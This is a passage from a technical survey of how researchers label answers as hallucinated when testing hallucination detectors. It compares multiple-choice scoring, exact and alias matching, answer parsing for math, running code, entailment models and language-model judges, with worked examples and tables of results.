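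The more serious problem is that the model may write an answer other than the option the program finds most probable. Averaged over the 36 models tested by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU is 39.9% when the program picks the most probable option and 62.0% when the model writes its answer and may reason first. The two procedures must therefore give different labels for at least 22% of the questions, on average. Reasoning explains little of the gap, because accuracy is still 59.4% when the model has to write its final answer immediately. On TruthfulQA, accuracy is 33.2% for the most probable option and 51.6% for written answers with reasoning allowed.

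A method that needs less computation takes the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by this method and 50.8% by its written answers. For one Mistral model the two scores were almost equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%, although similar totals don't show that the individual labels agree. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token choices depended more on the wording of the prompt than written answers did and showed more selection bias, a preference for certain options regardless of content. The models in both papers are old, but the comparison on 36 newer ones suggests that reading answers from probabilities is still unreliable.

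If a detector scores the written answer but the label comes from option probabilities, the score and the label can refer to different answers. A hidden-state probe trained on these labels would learn to predict a choice that the model might not make when it writes.

### What to do with a lucky guess

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions with four options and guesses the rest. A quarter of the guesses match the key, which adds another 10%. The labeler therefore marks 70% of the answers as correct, and one in seven of those is a lucky guess. In general, if the model knows a share k of the answers and each question has m options, the labeler marks k + (1 − k)/m of the answers as correct.

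Lucky guesses can keep the AUROC of a detector of guessing below 1. Suppose a detector gives every guess a score of 1 and every known answer a score of 0. Only the unlucky guesses have the label 1. AUROC compares these with random correct answers. Six out of seven correct answers are known, and the detector ranks those pairs correctly. The other one in seven is a lucky guess, so the scores tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is 6/7 + ½ × 1/7, or 0.93, even though the detector separates guesses from known answers perfectly.

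| Known | Options | Labeled correct | Luck among correct answers | AUROC of the guess detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 92.5% | 3% | 0.99 |
| 60% | 4 | 70% | 14% | 0.93 |
| 60% | 10 | 64% | 6% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 4 | 40% | 50% | 0.75 |

The problem is therefore worst on hard datasets. The 36 models averaged 31.8% on GPQA, which has four-option questions. A model with that score that guessed blindly whenever it didn't know would know only about 9% of the answers. More than 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and the detector of guesses could reach an AUROC of only 0.64. This is only a rough illustration, because real models can often rule out an option instead of guessing blindly.

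Both definitions of hallucination label a lucky guess 0, because the answer is true and the reference supports it. That label is right for a detector meant to stop false answers from reaching users, but wrong for one meant to warn users when the model is guessing. These aims rarely conflict on questions without answer options, because a model that has to guess a name without a list to choose from will rarely get it right.

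A preference for one option position causes a different error. If correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that knows nothing and always picks A is right a quarter of the time, as a random guesser would be. But it gives the same letter in every sample, so a detector that looks for disagreement between samples misses the three quarters of answers that are wrong, as it does with a repeated misconception. The labels are accurate here, so the poor result reflects a real failure of the detector.

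Shuffling the options several times and requiring the right answer in every order would expose the position preference and remove most lucky guesses. With four options, a blind guesser has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right in three independent orders. But the label would then measure whether repeated answers agree, as semantic entropy does.

### Names and numbers

For short written answers, the exact rule compares strings. *EffGen* first lowercases both texts and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so that "The Beatles" matches "beatles". If the strings still differ, it accepts an answer within two edits of the reference, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. This allows misspellings such as "Ghandi" for "Gandhi", but also wrong answers such as "1914" for "1918" and "Iran" for "Iraq".

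Alias matching is more tolerant of long answers. The dataset stores several accepted names for each answer, and the labeler returns 0 if any of them occurs in the model's output. As with ROUGE recall, a denial or a long list of guesses passes if it includes the right name. A simple character search will even find "Niger" inside "Nigeria". A correct answer fails if the name it uses isn't on the list, so "The Big Apple" would be labeled a hallucination if the list had only "New York" and "NYC".

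Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested string comparison on questions about a passage, but did not test alias matching. They told the models to finish with the exact words from the passage and scored that final answer with ROUGE-L. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly, but its measured accuracy was still 28.7 points too low. The researchers attribute many such errors to overly wordy final answers.

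Mathematical answers seem well suited to exact labels because a program such as Math-Verify can convert two expressions to symbolic form and test whether they are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. The program must first find the answer in the model's output, however. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries several formats in order on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, then falls back on the last number in the output. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs are unreadable under this rule, but almost every response to a word problem contains a number, and the last one may not be the answer. For example, the fallback would extract 20 instead of 2 from "She has $2 left out of her $20".

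A better test is to read the outputs and check the extracted answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 responses and reports a success rate of 98.7%, with 0.9% false positives. It attributes 47% of the failures to responses with several contradictory answers, but 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven responses, and no whole number of them makes 47%. It also excludes unreadable responses from its accuracy figures. That may be reasonable when measuring accuracy, but it would make a test of a hallucination detector easier, because the detector should catch responses that contradict themselves.

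Other models and harder problems give worse results. On the mathematical problems used by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Llama-3 70B put its answer in the wrong format more than 60% of the time, and its measured accuracy was 30.4 points too low. Almost all of that loss occurred because the program could not find the answer. For Gemma-3 27B, 9.7 of the 10.8 lost points came from the comparison after the program had found an answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports that most failures on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from missing final answers rather than the symbolic parser, but the main cause evidently depends on the model and the parser.

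Requiring a stricter format is a poor solution. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues required the models to write only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer work through the problem. The answers may be better formatted, but they are of little use for studying how the model normally answers.

Matching numeric answers also requires conventions. *EffGen* rounds to two decimal places, so 0.001 and 0.004 count as equal. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available script for a multilingual set of word problems. The script treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, but German uses the full stop to separate thousands. A correct German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, therefore becomes 1 and is labeled as hallucinated.

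The same paper found translation errors in the German questions that changed the right answer but not the key. A correct answer to the translated question is then labeled incorrect, and a better parser won't fix that. Models that follow the German wording closely may be mislabeled most often, because a model that misses the altered detail or has memorized the English original can still match the key.

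### Labels from running code

With code, a labeler can run the answer instead of comparing it with a reference. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,951 test cases built this way in seven programming languages. Each case is a real source file with a gap. The language model Claude Sonnet changed one element of the original code for the gap to something plausible that does not exist, such as an invented method or package. The researchers then ran both versions in an isolated environment and kept a case only if the original ran without errors and the altered version failed with the expected error, such as Python's AttributeError for a missing method.

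Three human experts then reviewed the 1,957 cases that had passed. They accepted 1,744, edited 207 to make the invented code fit its context better, and rejected six. The researchers reran the edited cases before releasing them.

Running code accepts many correct answers that exact match rejects. The best of the 11 models that Erfanian and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reproduced the original code character for character in 54.1% of cases, but 84.5% of its completions passed when the researchers ran them. Exact match would therefore label roughly a third of its passing completions as hallucinated. Running code also catches errors that judges miss. The strongest of eight language-model judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, accepted the original code and rejected the version with an invented element in 92.1% of cases, but in only 83.4% when that element was an import.

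This method defines hallucination narrowly. A completion can run without errors and still compute the wrong result, but Erfanian and colleagues leave out logic errors, off-by-one errors and outdated functions because detecting them would need project-specific tests or human judgment. They therefore call the benchmark a lower bound on hallucination. The method also misses some invented names, because Python functions often accept any named argument and may raise no error for an invented one. Only 22 Python cases involve invented arguments. Because the method needs files that run on their own, the researchers had to exclude about 95% of the files they collected.

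Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, can catch some of the logic errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues use them for their code tasks. The tests cover only the inputs that whoever wrote them thought of, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Even a perfect multiple-choice label shows only whether the model picked the right option, and most users ask questions without giving options. Options can help a model that could not have produced the answer itself, since it may recognize the right one or eliminate the others. They can also lead it to choose a wrong answer that it would not have generated without them.

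*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested how much this matters on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. It removed the options, let models answer freely, and used a language model to decide whether each answer matched the reference. These decisions agreed with human grading about as well as human graders agreed with one another. Multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the human grades, and several models changed places in the ranking. A model can choose the right option and write a wrong answer to the same question, so the disagreement doesn't mean that the multiple-choice keys were wrong. Each label can be accurate for its own task.

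The available evidence suggests that the detectors that do best on multiple-choice questions won't necessarily do best on free answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different tasks favored different detectors and that simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that no type of detector was best throughout. When Llama 3.1 8B graded its own answers, the AUROC was 0.80 on mathematics and 0.50 on Belebele, a multilingual multiple-choice dataset. The range of languages may explain part of that difference.

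A bare letter also gives some detectors very little information. An entailment model can detect that "Paris" and "Lyon" are incompatible answers, but it can't make that comparison with "B" and "C". One of Li and colleagues' detectors, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, uses an entailment model to check whether other sampled answers contradict the main one. Before scoring, their program replaces a letter with the option's text, if it has that text. They describe no such step for semantic entropy, which also relies on an entailment model. Without that step, a low AUROC on multiple-choice questions could reflect the missing text rather than a weakness in the method.

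The replacement changes the detector's input but not the label. Li and colleagues label every dataset with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, including the multiple-choice and code tasks, because they want one procedure for all of them. This gives up the main advantage of those tasks, which is that answers can be checked without a judge. GPT-4o-mini assesses programs without running them, although both code datasets come with tests that could have shown whether the programs were correct.

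Multiple-choice labels are therefore most useful for testing a detector meant for multiple-choice questions, provided someone has checked the extracted letters by hand for each model. They are weak evidence of how well a detector works on free-form answers. Mathematics and code tasks are closer to ordinary use because the model has to produce the answer itself, but most factual questions have no test that a program could run.

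## Labels from entailment models

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, can label an answer by reading it together with a reference or a source document and estimating whether the answer follows. Because its task is to compare meanings, it can in principle recognize a correct answer that uses different words from the reference, which word counting and exact matching cannot do. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of classifier to group sampled answers.

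Researchers developed most of these labelers to check summaries against articles, so the evidence about their accuracy comes mainly from texts with a source document. That evidence may not apply to trivia questions whose reference answer is one or two words long.

### What entailment adds to word counting

*TRUE* (2022) compared automatic checks on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and factual claims, where people had judged whether each text was consistent with a source. An entailment model picked out the inconsistent texts with an average AUROC of 0.815, against 0.692 for ROUGE-L and 0.638 for token F1. These averages leave out two datasets that overlap with another method's training data. Token F1 did better than the entailment model on one dataset of dialogue replies, with 0.864 against 0.826, because the consistent replies there shared far more words with the source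 than the inconsistent ones did.

An entailment model also gives the same pair of texts the same probabilities every time, and researchers can keep a copy of it. A prompted language model can be less steady. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) checked 40 claims about a cartoon against descriptions of the frames that the claims cited. A language model with 3 billion parameters rejected all 40 under a strict prompt, including some that nearly repeated the description, and accepted all 40 under a softer one. A small entailment model accepted all 19 claims that answered ordinary questions and rejected 11 of the 14 that answered questions with a false premise, such as what color the car was in a film without a car. Kumar read the other three and found them true. The test is tiny, and results from a 3-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the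 much larger models that researchers normally use as judges.

Entailment models can also label answers quickly and cheaply. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) checked about 430 news summaries a minute on one graphics processor. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. Larger models still perform better, though. In *TRUE*, average AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.768 when the researchers replaced their 11-billion-parameter model with a smaller version.

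The strongest case for using an entailment model is in tasks where an answer should stay within a source. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer should come from the company's current documents, because plans differ and change. Supplying a model with such documents is called retrieval-augmented generation. RAGTruth, a widely used dataset of texts that models wrote from sources, also treats the source as the limit on what a text should say. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), RAGTruth's annotators marked four kinds of error: evident and subtle conflicts with the source, and evident and subtle additions of baseless information.

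### From three probabilities to one label

An entailment model takes two texts in a fixed order, a premise that it treats as given and a hypothesis that it checks against the premise. It returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and "neutral" (neither of the two), which add up to 1.

A labeler needs a rule that turns the model's probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction into a 0 or a 1 (hallucinated), and the rules differ in how they treat "neutral". A strict rule returns 0 only if entailment is the most probable outcome, so a neutral answer counts as hallucinated. Many researchers use a version of the strict rule that returns 1 when the entailment probability is below a threshold. A lenient rule returns 1 only if contradiction is the most probable outcome. If the model gives 0.3 to entailment, 0.6 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction, the strict label is 1 and the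 lenient label is 0.

The strict rule measures reference faithfulness. The lenient rule resembles a test of factual correctness but catches fewer errors. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" is neutral because the reference doesn't mention a founding date, so the lenient rule accepts the false date. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is true but neutral for the same reason. No rule based on the three probabilities can reliably separate the false detail from the true one, because the reference has no bearing on either.

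In Kumar's test, the model classified seven of the 11 rejected fabrications as neutral and four as contradictions. A claim about a car doesn't contradict a description of squirrels in a forest, so a good entailment model should label it neutral. The lenient rule would have missed all seven neutral fabrications.

Laban and colleagues compared the three probabilities on six datasets of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of inconsistent summaries that the labeler marks and the share of consistent ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy was 74.4% with entailment alone, 72.5% with contradiction alone and 71.2% with neutral alone. Their method learned how to weigh the probabilities and had a separate threshold for each dataset, so even a slightly raised contradiction probability could count against a summary. The small gap between the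 entailment and contradiction scores therefore does not show that the lenient rule is nearly as good as the strict one.

Some entailment models, such as the one in *mFACE* (2022), return only entailment or non-entailment, so neutral and contradictory texts fall into the same class. Datasets with human labels usually group the two as well. *TRUE* counts neutral texts as inconsistent, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as unfaithful whether annotators chose "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned". Good results on such datasets show that strict entailment can reproduce labels for faithfulness to a reference, but not that it can label answers to open questions for truth. On open questions, Valjakka and colleagues found almost no agreement between strict entailment and factual-correctness labels.

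### The wording and order of the pair

Suppose the question is "In which year did the Titanic sink?" and the reference is "1912". A researcher could use the answer as the hypothesis, with either the reference alone or the question and reference together as the premise. The researcher could also reverse the second pair, so that the answer is the premise and the question with its reference is the hypothesis. The table shows what an error-free entailment model would return.

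| Answer | True? | Premise: "1912" | Premise: question and "1912" | Premise: the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic sank in 1912. | yes | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| The Titanic sank in April 1912. | yes | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| The Titanic sank in the 1910s. | yes | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| The Titanic sank in 1912 on its way to Sydney. | no | neutral | neutral | entailment |
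| The Titanic sank in 1915. | no | neutral | contradiction | contradiction |

A bare year neither entails nor contradicts a statement about a ship, so the strict rule marks all five answers as hallucinated and the lenient rule marks none. Real entailment models are harder to predict on such input because they are trained mostly on sentence pairs. A model might return "entailment" just because the same number occurs in both texts, in which case the label would reflect only word overlap.

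When the question is attached, the strict rule mislabels only "April 1912", which adds a true detail that the reference lacks. Reversing the pair, so that the answer must entail the reference, fixes that error but accepts the answer with the voyage to Sydney, because an answer can add something false and still entail the reference. The reversed pair also rejects "the 1910s", which is true but less precise than the reference. Requiring entailment in both directions, as semantic entropy does when it groups answers, would accept only the first answer.

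A researcher can combine the question and the reference by placing the reference after the question or by having a model rewrite the two as a statement. Placing the reference after the question may work better. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, prepared training data both ways and got worse results from rewriting because many of the rewritten sentences were poor. A newer language model did not solve the problem. They checked answers against passages, but poorly rewritten references could worsen results in the same way.

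The problem is smaller when the reference is a full text. In *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (2024) used an entailment model to check machine translations, definitions and paraphrases, with references as the premises. The model's labels matched the annotators' majority label on 77.7% of items in one part of the data and 78.0% in the other. Labels from embedding similarity matched on 70.6% and 65.8%, and those from the better of two prompted 7-billion-parameter language models matched on 70.0% and 69.4%.

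### Long sources and long answers

An entailment model can make serious errors when it is given a whole article and a whole summary at once. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the model gave a summary an entailment probability of 0.91, even though the article does not support the summary's third sentence. They therefore split both texts into sentences and ran the model on every pairing of an article sentence with a summary sentence. The table gives the entailment probabilities.

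| Premise | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column shows how well the article supports that summary sentence, and the third sentence clearly stands out. The simpler version of SummaC then averages these values, which gives 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5 the summary would pass despite its unsupported sentence. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) scores an answer by its least supported sentence instead:

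S = 1 − min over answer sentences r of [max over documents d of P(d entails r)].

Applying this to the table, with article sentences in place of documents, gives 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, a clear hallucination. Taking the minimum is closer to the definition of reference faithfulness, under which one unsupported claim makes an answer unfaithful. But a single mistake by the entailment model is then enough to mark a correct answer as hallucinated, and such mistakes are more likely in longer answers.

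SummaC's other version uses all the entailment probabilities for each summary sentence, not just the highest. It counts how many article sentences fall into each of 50 probability bands, then combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

Whether splitting texts into sentences helps depends on the model. When Laban and colleagues used a model trained only on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, the simpler version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. When they added VitaminC, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, to the training data, it scored 72.1% on both.

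Splitting creates its own problem when a claim draws on several sentences. In Yu and colleagues' example policy, one sentence limits an offer to new users who verify their identity, another, two sentences later, allows eligible users one seven-day extension, and a third limits the offer to the free trial. Together they support the claim that verified new users can extend their trial once by a week, but no single sentence or pair of neighboring sentences does. Yu and colleagues therefore check each claim against short overlapping pieces of the source and then against the whole source.

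### Models built to check sources

Researchers have also trained models specifically for this task or adapted their training data to it. The table shows how much the methods differ.

| Method | Training data | Treatment of long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model in *TRUE* | Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | reads the source and the text whole |
| SummaC | MNLI and VitaminC; artificial summaries for the weights | compares sentence pairs |
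| AlignScore | 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase | compares each answer sentence with pieces of about 350 tokens and averages the best scores |
| LIM-RA | about 490,000 examples, mostly a cleaned selection of AlignScore's data, plus altered names and numbers | as AlignScore |
| MiniCheck | realistic factual errors constructed with GPT-4 | learns to check each fact and combine sentences |

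Wang, Kulkarni and Qi built LIM-RA after finding errors in AlignScore's training data. Many question-answering datasets contain no wrong answers, so AlignScore used a language model to generate some. Some of the generated answers were actually correct, which taught AlignScore to reject correct answers. LIM-RA uses about a tenth as much data and has a higher average score on each of the four benchmarks in their comparison.

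Training data matters most for small models. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) replaced MNLI with synthetic examples from many domains and improved results on the TRUE datasets by 8.6% for the smallest model and 3.0% for the largest. It also describes TrueTeacher, a dataset labeled by a 540-billion-parameter language model. A small classifier trained on such labels can inherit the larger model's errors. MiniCheck similarly depends on GPT-4, so its agreement with a GPT-4 judge would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated labelers.

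The company Vectara sells a checker that returns a single score for a whole answer. The score is enough to label the answer, but it doesn't show which claim lacks support.

### Where entailment models go wrong

Small changes to numbers and names can produce large errors. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi gave AlignScore a source in which mountains reach "about 2,000 ft". The claim that their typical elevation is "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. When they changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, when it should have fallen much further. LIM-RA handled both changes much better. Its extra examples with altered names and numbers raised its average AUROC only from 0.823 to 0.831, so these errors may be rare in the benchmarks. They could matter more for question answering, where the whole reference is often a name or a number.

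There is less evidence about negation. Laban and colleagues mention it as one kind of summary error, but their results don't separate it from other kinds. Negation can also be lost before the text reaches the entailment model, because a program that splits an answer into claims may drop a "not". Yu and colleagues designed their splitting step to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may".

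Texts with nearly the same words but different meanings are hard for any labeler. In PAWS, one of the TRUE datasets, some pairs differ only because two names are swapped, so that a record's producer becomes its drummer. Token F1 ignores word order and reaches an AUROC of only 0.511. The entailment model reaches 0.864, but ROUGE-L, which compares words in order without modeling their meaning, reaches 0.822.

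A small error in a mostly correct text is also easy to miss. In one example from *TRUE*, the source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word, and all three of the best methods missed the error in a reply that called "philately" itself a French word. Of 180 difficult cases the researchers read, 21 involved subtle errors of this kind. The opposite error occurs in dialogue, where an entailment model may mark a remark such as "I've never heard of stamps" as unsupported, although it makes no factual claim about the source.

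Accuracy also falls with long premises. In *TRUE*, the best methods all did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, although the entailment model still had an AUROC above 0.825 for sources of more than 500. Length may not be the only cause, because the long sources are mostly news articles and the short ones come from dialogue and fact-checking. Language models have similar trouble. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared sources of over 5,000 characters with sources of under 1,000, the F1 of all six detectors was lower by 0.09 to 0.23. (F1 here combines the precision and recall of the labels. It also depends on how common hallucinations are in each group.)

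### Agreement with human labels

SummaC's best result of 74.4% means that about a quarter of its labels would be wrong on a set with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent summaries. That result was still five points better than the best method without an entailment model. Laban and colleagues used human labels to choose a threshold for each dataset, and a researcher who wants to avoid human labeling won't have those labels. The entailment model in *TRUE* did about as well, with an average accuracy of 74.7%, but the researchers chose its thresholds on the same examples they used to measure accuracy.

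Wang, Kulkarni and Qi report that AlignScore has an average AUROC of 0.829 on five of the SummaC datasets and 0.862 on TRUE. The TRUE average drops to 0.820 without three datasets that resemble AlignScore's training data. On seven newer datasets, most of them containing hallucinations deliberately generated with ChatGPT, AlignScore reached only 0.685 and LIM-RA 0.732.

More recently, in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split 916 RAGTruth answers into claims and checked each claim against its source. In place of an entailment classifier, they used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and asked it whether the source supported the claim. The claim's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They could match 6,921 claims to the passages that RAGTruth's annotators had marked,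 and 1,206 of these claims overlapped a marked hallucination.

The verifier ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but its labels were much worse. At a threshold of 0.5 it marked 2,584 claims as unsupported, and the annotators had marked only 1,035 of those, so its precision was 0.401. Its recall was 0.858. These counts give a kappa of about 0.40. A labeler that marked every claim as supported would have agreed with the annotators more often (83% against 75%), though it would have found no hallucinations. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised precision only to 0.464.

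Some of the disagreement may come from annotators missing unsupported claims. Yu and colleagues report that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. When they re-annotated 2,675 answers themselves, they found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. Some of the 1,549 claims that only the verifier marked are therefore probably unsupported. But all the claims came from answers that a detector had already flagged, where unsupported claims are more common, so precision would probably be lower on a random sample of answers.

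The corrected labels do not make the task easy. Among the existing checkers that Yu and colleagues compared, the highest F1 was 0.424 on the 408 answers and 0.724 on their own larger set. Their method, which uses a language model to judge each claim, reached 0.776 and 0.845 on the same two sets.

Human labels have errors in other datasets too. *TRUE* reports wrong labels in 10 of 100 random examples and in 35 of 80 examples on which the three best methods had all failed. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues estimate that their individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, even after two rounds of training. They combined several votes for each sentence to improve accuracy.

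### What splitting an answer into claims changes

Splitting an answer into claims shows which parts lack support, even when the rest is well supported. To label the whole answer, researchers usually mark it as hallucinated if any claim fails, so the chance of mislabeling a clean answer grows with the number of claims. The verifier of Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected about 27% of the claims that annotators had left unmarked, and the answers contained between eight and nine claims on average. If its errors were independent, it would reject at least one claim in more than 90% of entirely clean answers of that length. The measured figure was close to that, with the system editing 83.5% of the answers that annotators considered clean.

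Splitting an answer into claims does not change what counts as a hallucination. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" becomes one claim about the capital and one about the river. With the question attached, the reference "Paris" entails the first claim and is neutral about the second, so the strict rule still marks the answer as a hallucination. An entailment model needs a premise that mentions the river to label the second claim correctly. A language model might label it correctly without that premise, using what it learned in training about where Paris is.

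## Labels from language-model judges and human annotators

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the question, the reference, the answer, and instructions for labeling the answer. Unlike an entailment model, it can follow a definition of hallucination written in ordinary language and use knowledge from its training. A researcher can therefore ask it whether an answer is true, not just whether the reference supports it. But its labels depend on how the researcher words the instructions.

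### Why researchers use judges

Judges handle differences in wording better than most automatic labelers. A judge can accept "The Big Apple" for "New York" without a list of aliases, and it can find a two-word answer inside a long sentence without penalizing the answer for the other words.

Comparisons with human labels support this. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge agreed with people far better than ROUGE-L did. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. AlignScore and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, matched the human labels best, ahead of every labeler based on word overlap or embeddings. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.78 on one model's answers. No overlap, embedding or entailment labeler got above 0.5, even with a threshold chosen to fit the human labels.

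Researchers can also use judges to label the output of new models without hiring annotators again. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the attention maps of some language models and tested it on others. RAGTruth has human labels for only some of the six models in their main experiment, so they used Qwen2.5-32B to label the output of the rest. Their results for those models depend on the accuracy of that judge. When Mulakkayala and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B check RAGTruth claims, it rejected many that the annotators had left unmarked.

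A judge needs far more computation than word counting, and its labels are harder to reproduce. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice with the same prompt on the same answers. On the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, its labels differed from the human labels on 36 answers in one run and 28 in the other. A judge may also make some of the same errors as the detector it helps to test.

Human annotators are even slower than language-model judges, but they can look things up, and researchers need a standard to measure a judge against. Researchers usually compromise by having people label a few hundred answers and having a judge that agrees well with them label the rest.

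### From a prompt to a 0 or a 1

A judge prompt has to define a hallucination, tell the judge what evidence it may use and specify the format of the reply. The simplest prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested applies reference faithfulness, which counts any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support as a hallucination. The prompt forbids outside knowledge. The judge must return a label of 0 or 1 and a confidence between 0 and 1, in a fixed format that a program can read. If the format is wrong, the program tries to repair it and drops the reply only if that fails.

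Their factual-correctness prompt adds the rule that information can be missing from the reference without contradicting it. It then takes the judge through five questions:

1. Does the answer match the reference or clearly paraphrase it? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does it add a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific detail that is false? The label is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
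3. Does the main answer conflict with the reference? If so, the label is 1.
4. Is the answer a refusal or an expression of uncertainty? If so, the label is 0.
5. Does it contain a specific detail that is false? The label is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

If the reference answer is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" gets a 1 at question 2 and "Lyon" gets a 1 at question 3. "A large city on a river" reaches question 5 and gets a 0, although it doesn't name the capital, because the prompt counts vague answers like this as poor but not as hallucinations.

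Farquhar and colleagues use a prompt that asks only whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one, and they record "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. "A large city on a river" would presumably get a "no", so the two prompts would give it opposite labels. Other schemes have a third category for refusals, and the researcher then has to decide whether to count a refusal as 0 or 1.

### What to do with refusals

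*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* does the opposite and labels an answer as truthful if the model explicitly says that it doesn't know. (In that paper 1 means truthful, so its label for a refusal corresponds to a 0 here.)

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama answered the 3,610 NQ-Open questions with five examples in its prompt, and the judge accepted 29.2% of the answers, or about 1,054. Another 692 were refusals, which leaves about 1,864 wrong answers. A detector that gives every refusal a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0 cannot tell a true answer from a false one.

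| Treatment of refusals | Labeled 1 | Labeled 0 | AUROC of the refusal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 2,556 | 1,054 | 0.64 |
| Not hallucinated | 1,864 | 1,746 | 0.30 |
| Left out | 1,864 | 1,054 | 0.50 |

The same useless detector looks moderately good under the rule in *The Illusion of Progress* and much worse than chance under the rule in *CHORD*. Real detectors' scores can also depend on whether an answer is a refusal, because refusals have typical wordings and lengths. Results from papers with different refusal rules are therefore hard to compare when the model refuses often.

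How to label a refusal depends on what the detector is for. A refusal contains nothing false, so a system that warns users about false statements doesn't need to flag it. But if the aim is to predict whether the model will answer correctly, a refusal counts as a failure. Researchers could also leave refusals out and report their number separately, but each model's detector results would then cover a different set of questions, since some models refuse more than others.

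### Answers that go beyond the reference

A more basic disagreement is over whether an answer is a hallucination if it adds something true to a correct answer, as in "Paris, which lies on the Seine". It is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues set out to measure how much the choice of criterion affects labels in practice.

The study used 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labeled all of them for factual correctness, using Wikipedia or a web search when the reference didn't settle a claim. The annotator judged 401 answers hallucinated and 499 correct. The hallucination rate was 72% on HotpotQA and about 30% on each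 of the other two datasets. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two annotators was high (kappa = 0.808).

Seven judges then labeled the same answers. The table shows their errors, summed over the three models' answers, with the first annotator's labels treated as correct.

| Judge | Correct answers marked, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers marked, correctness prompt | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness prompt | Hallucinations missed, correctness prompt |
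|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

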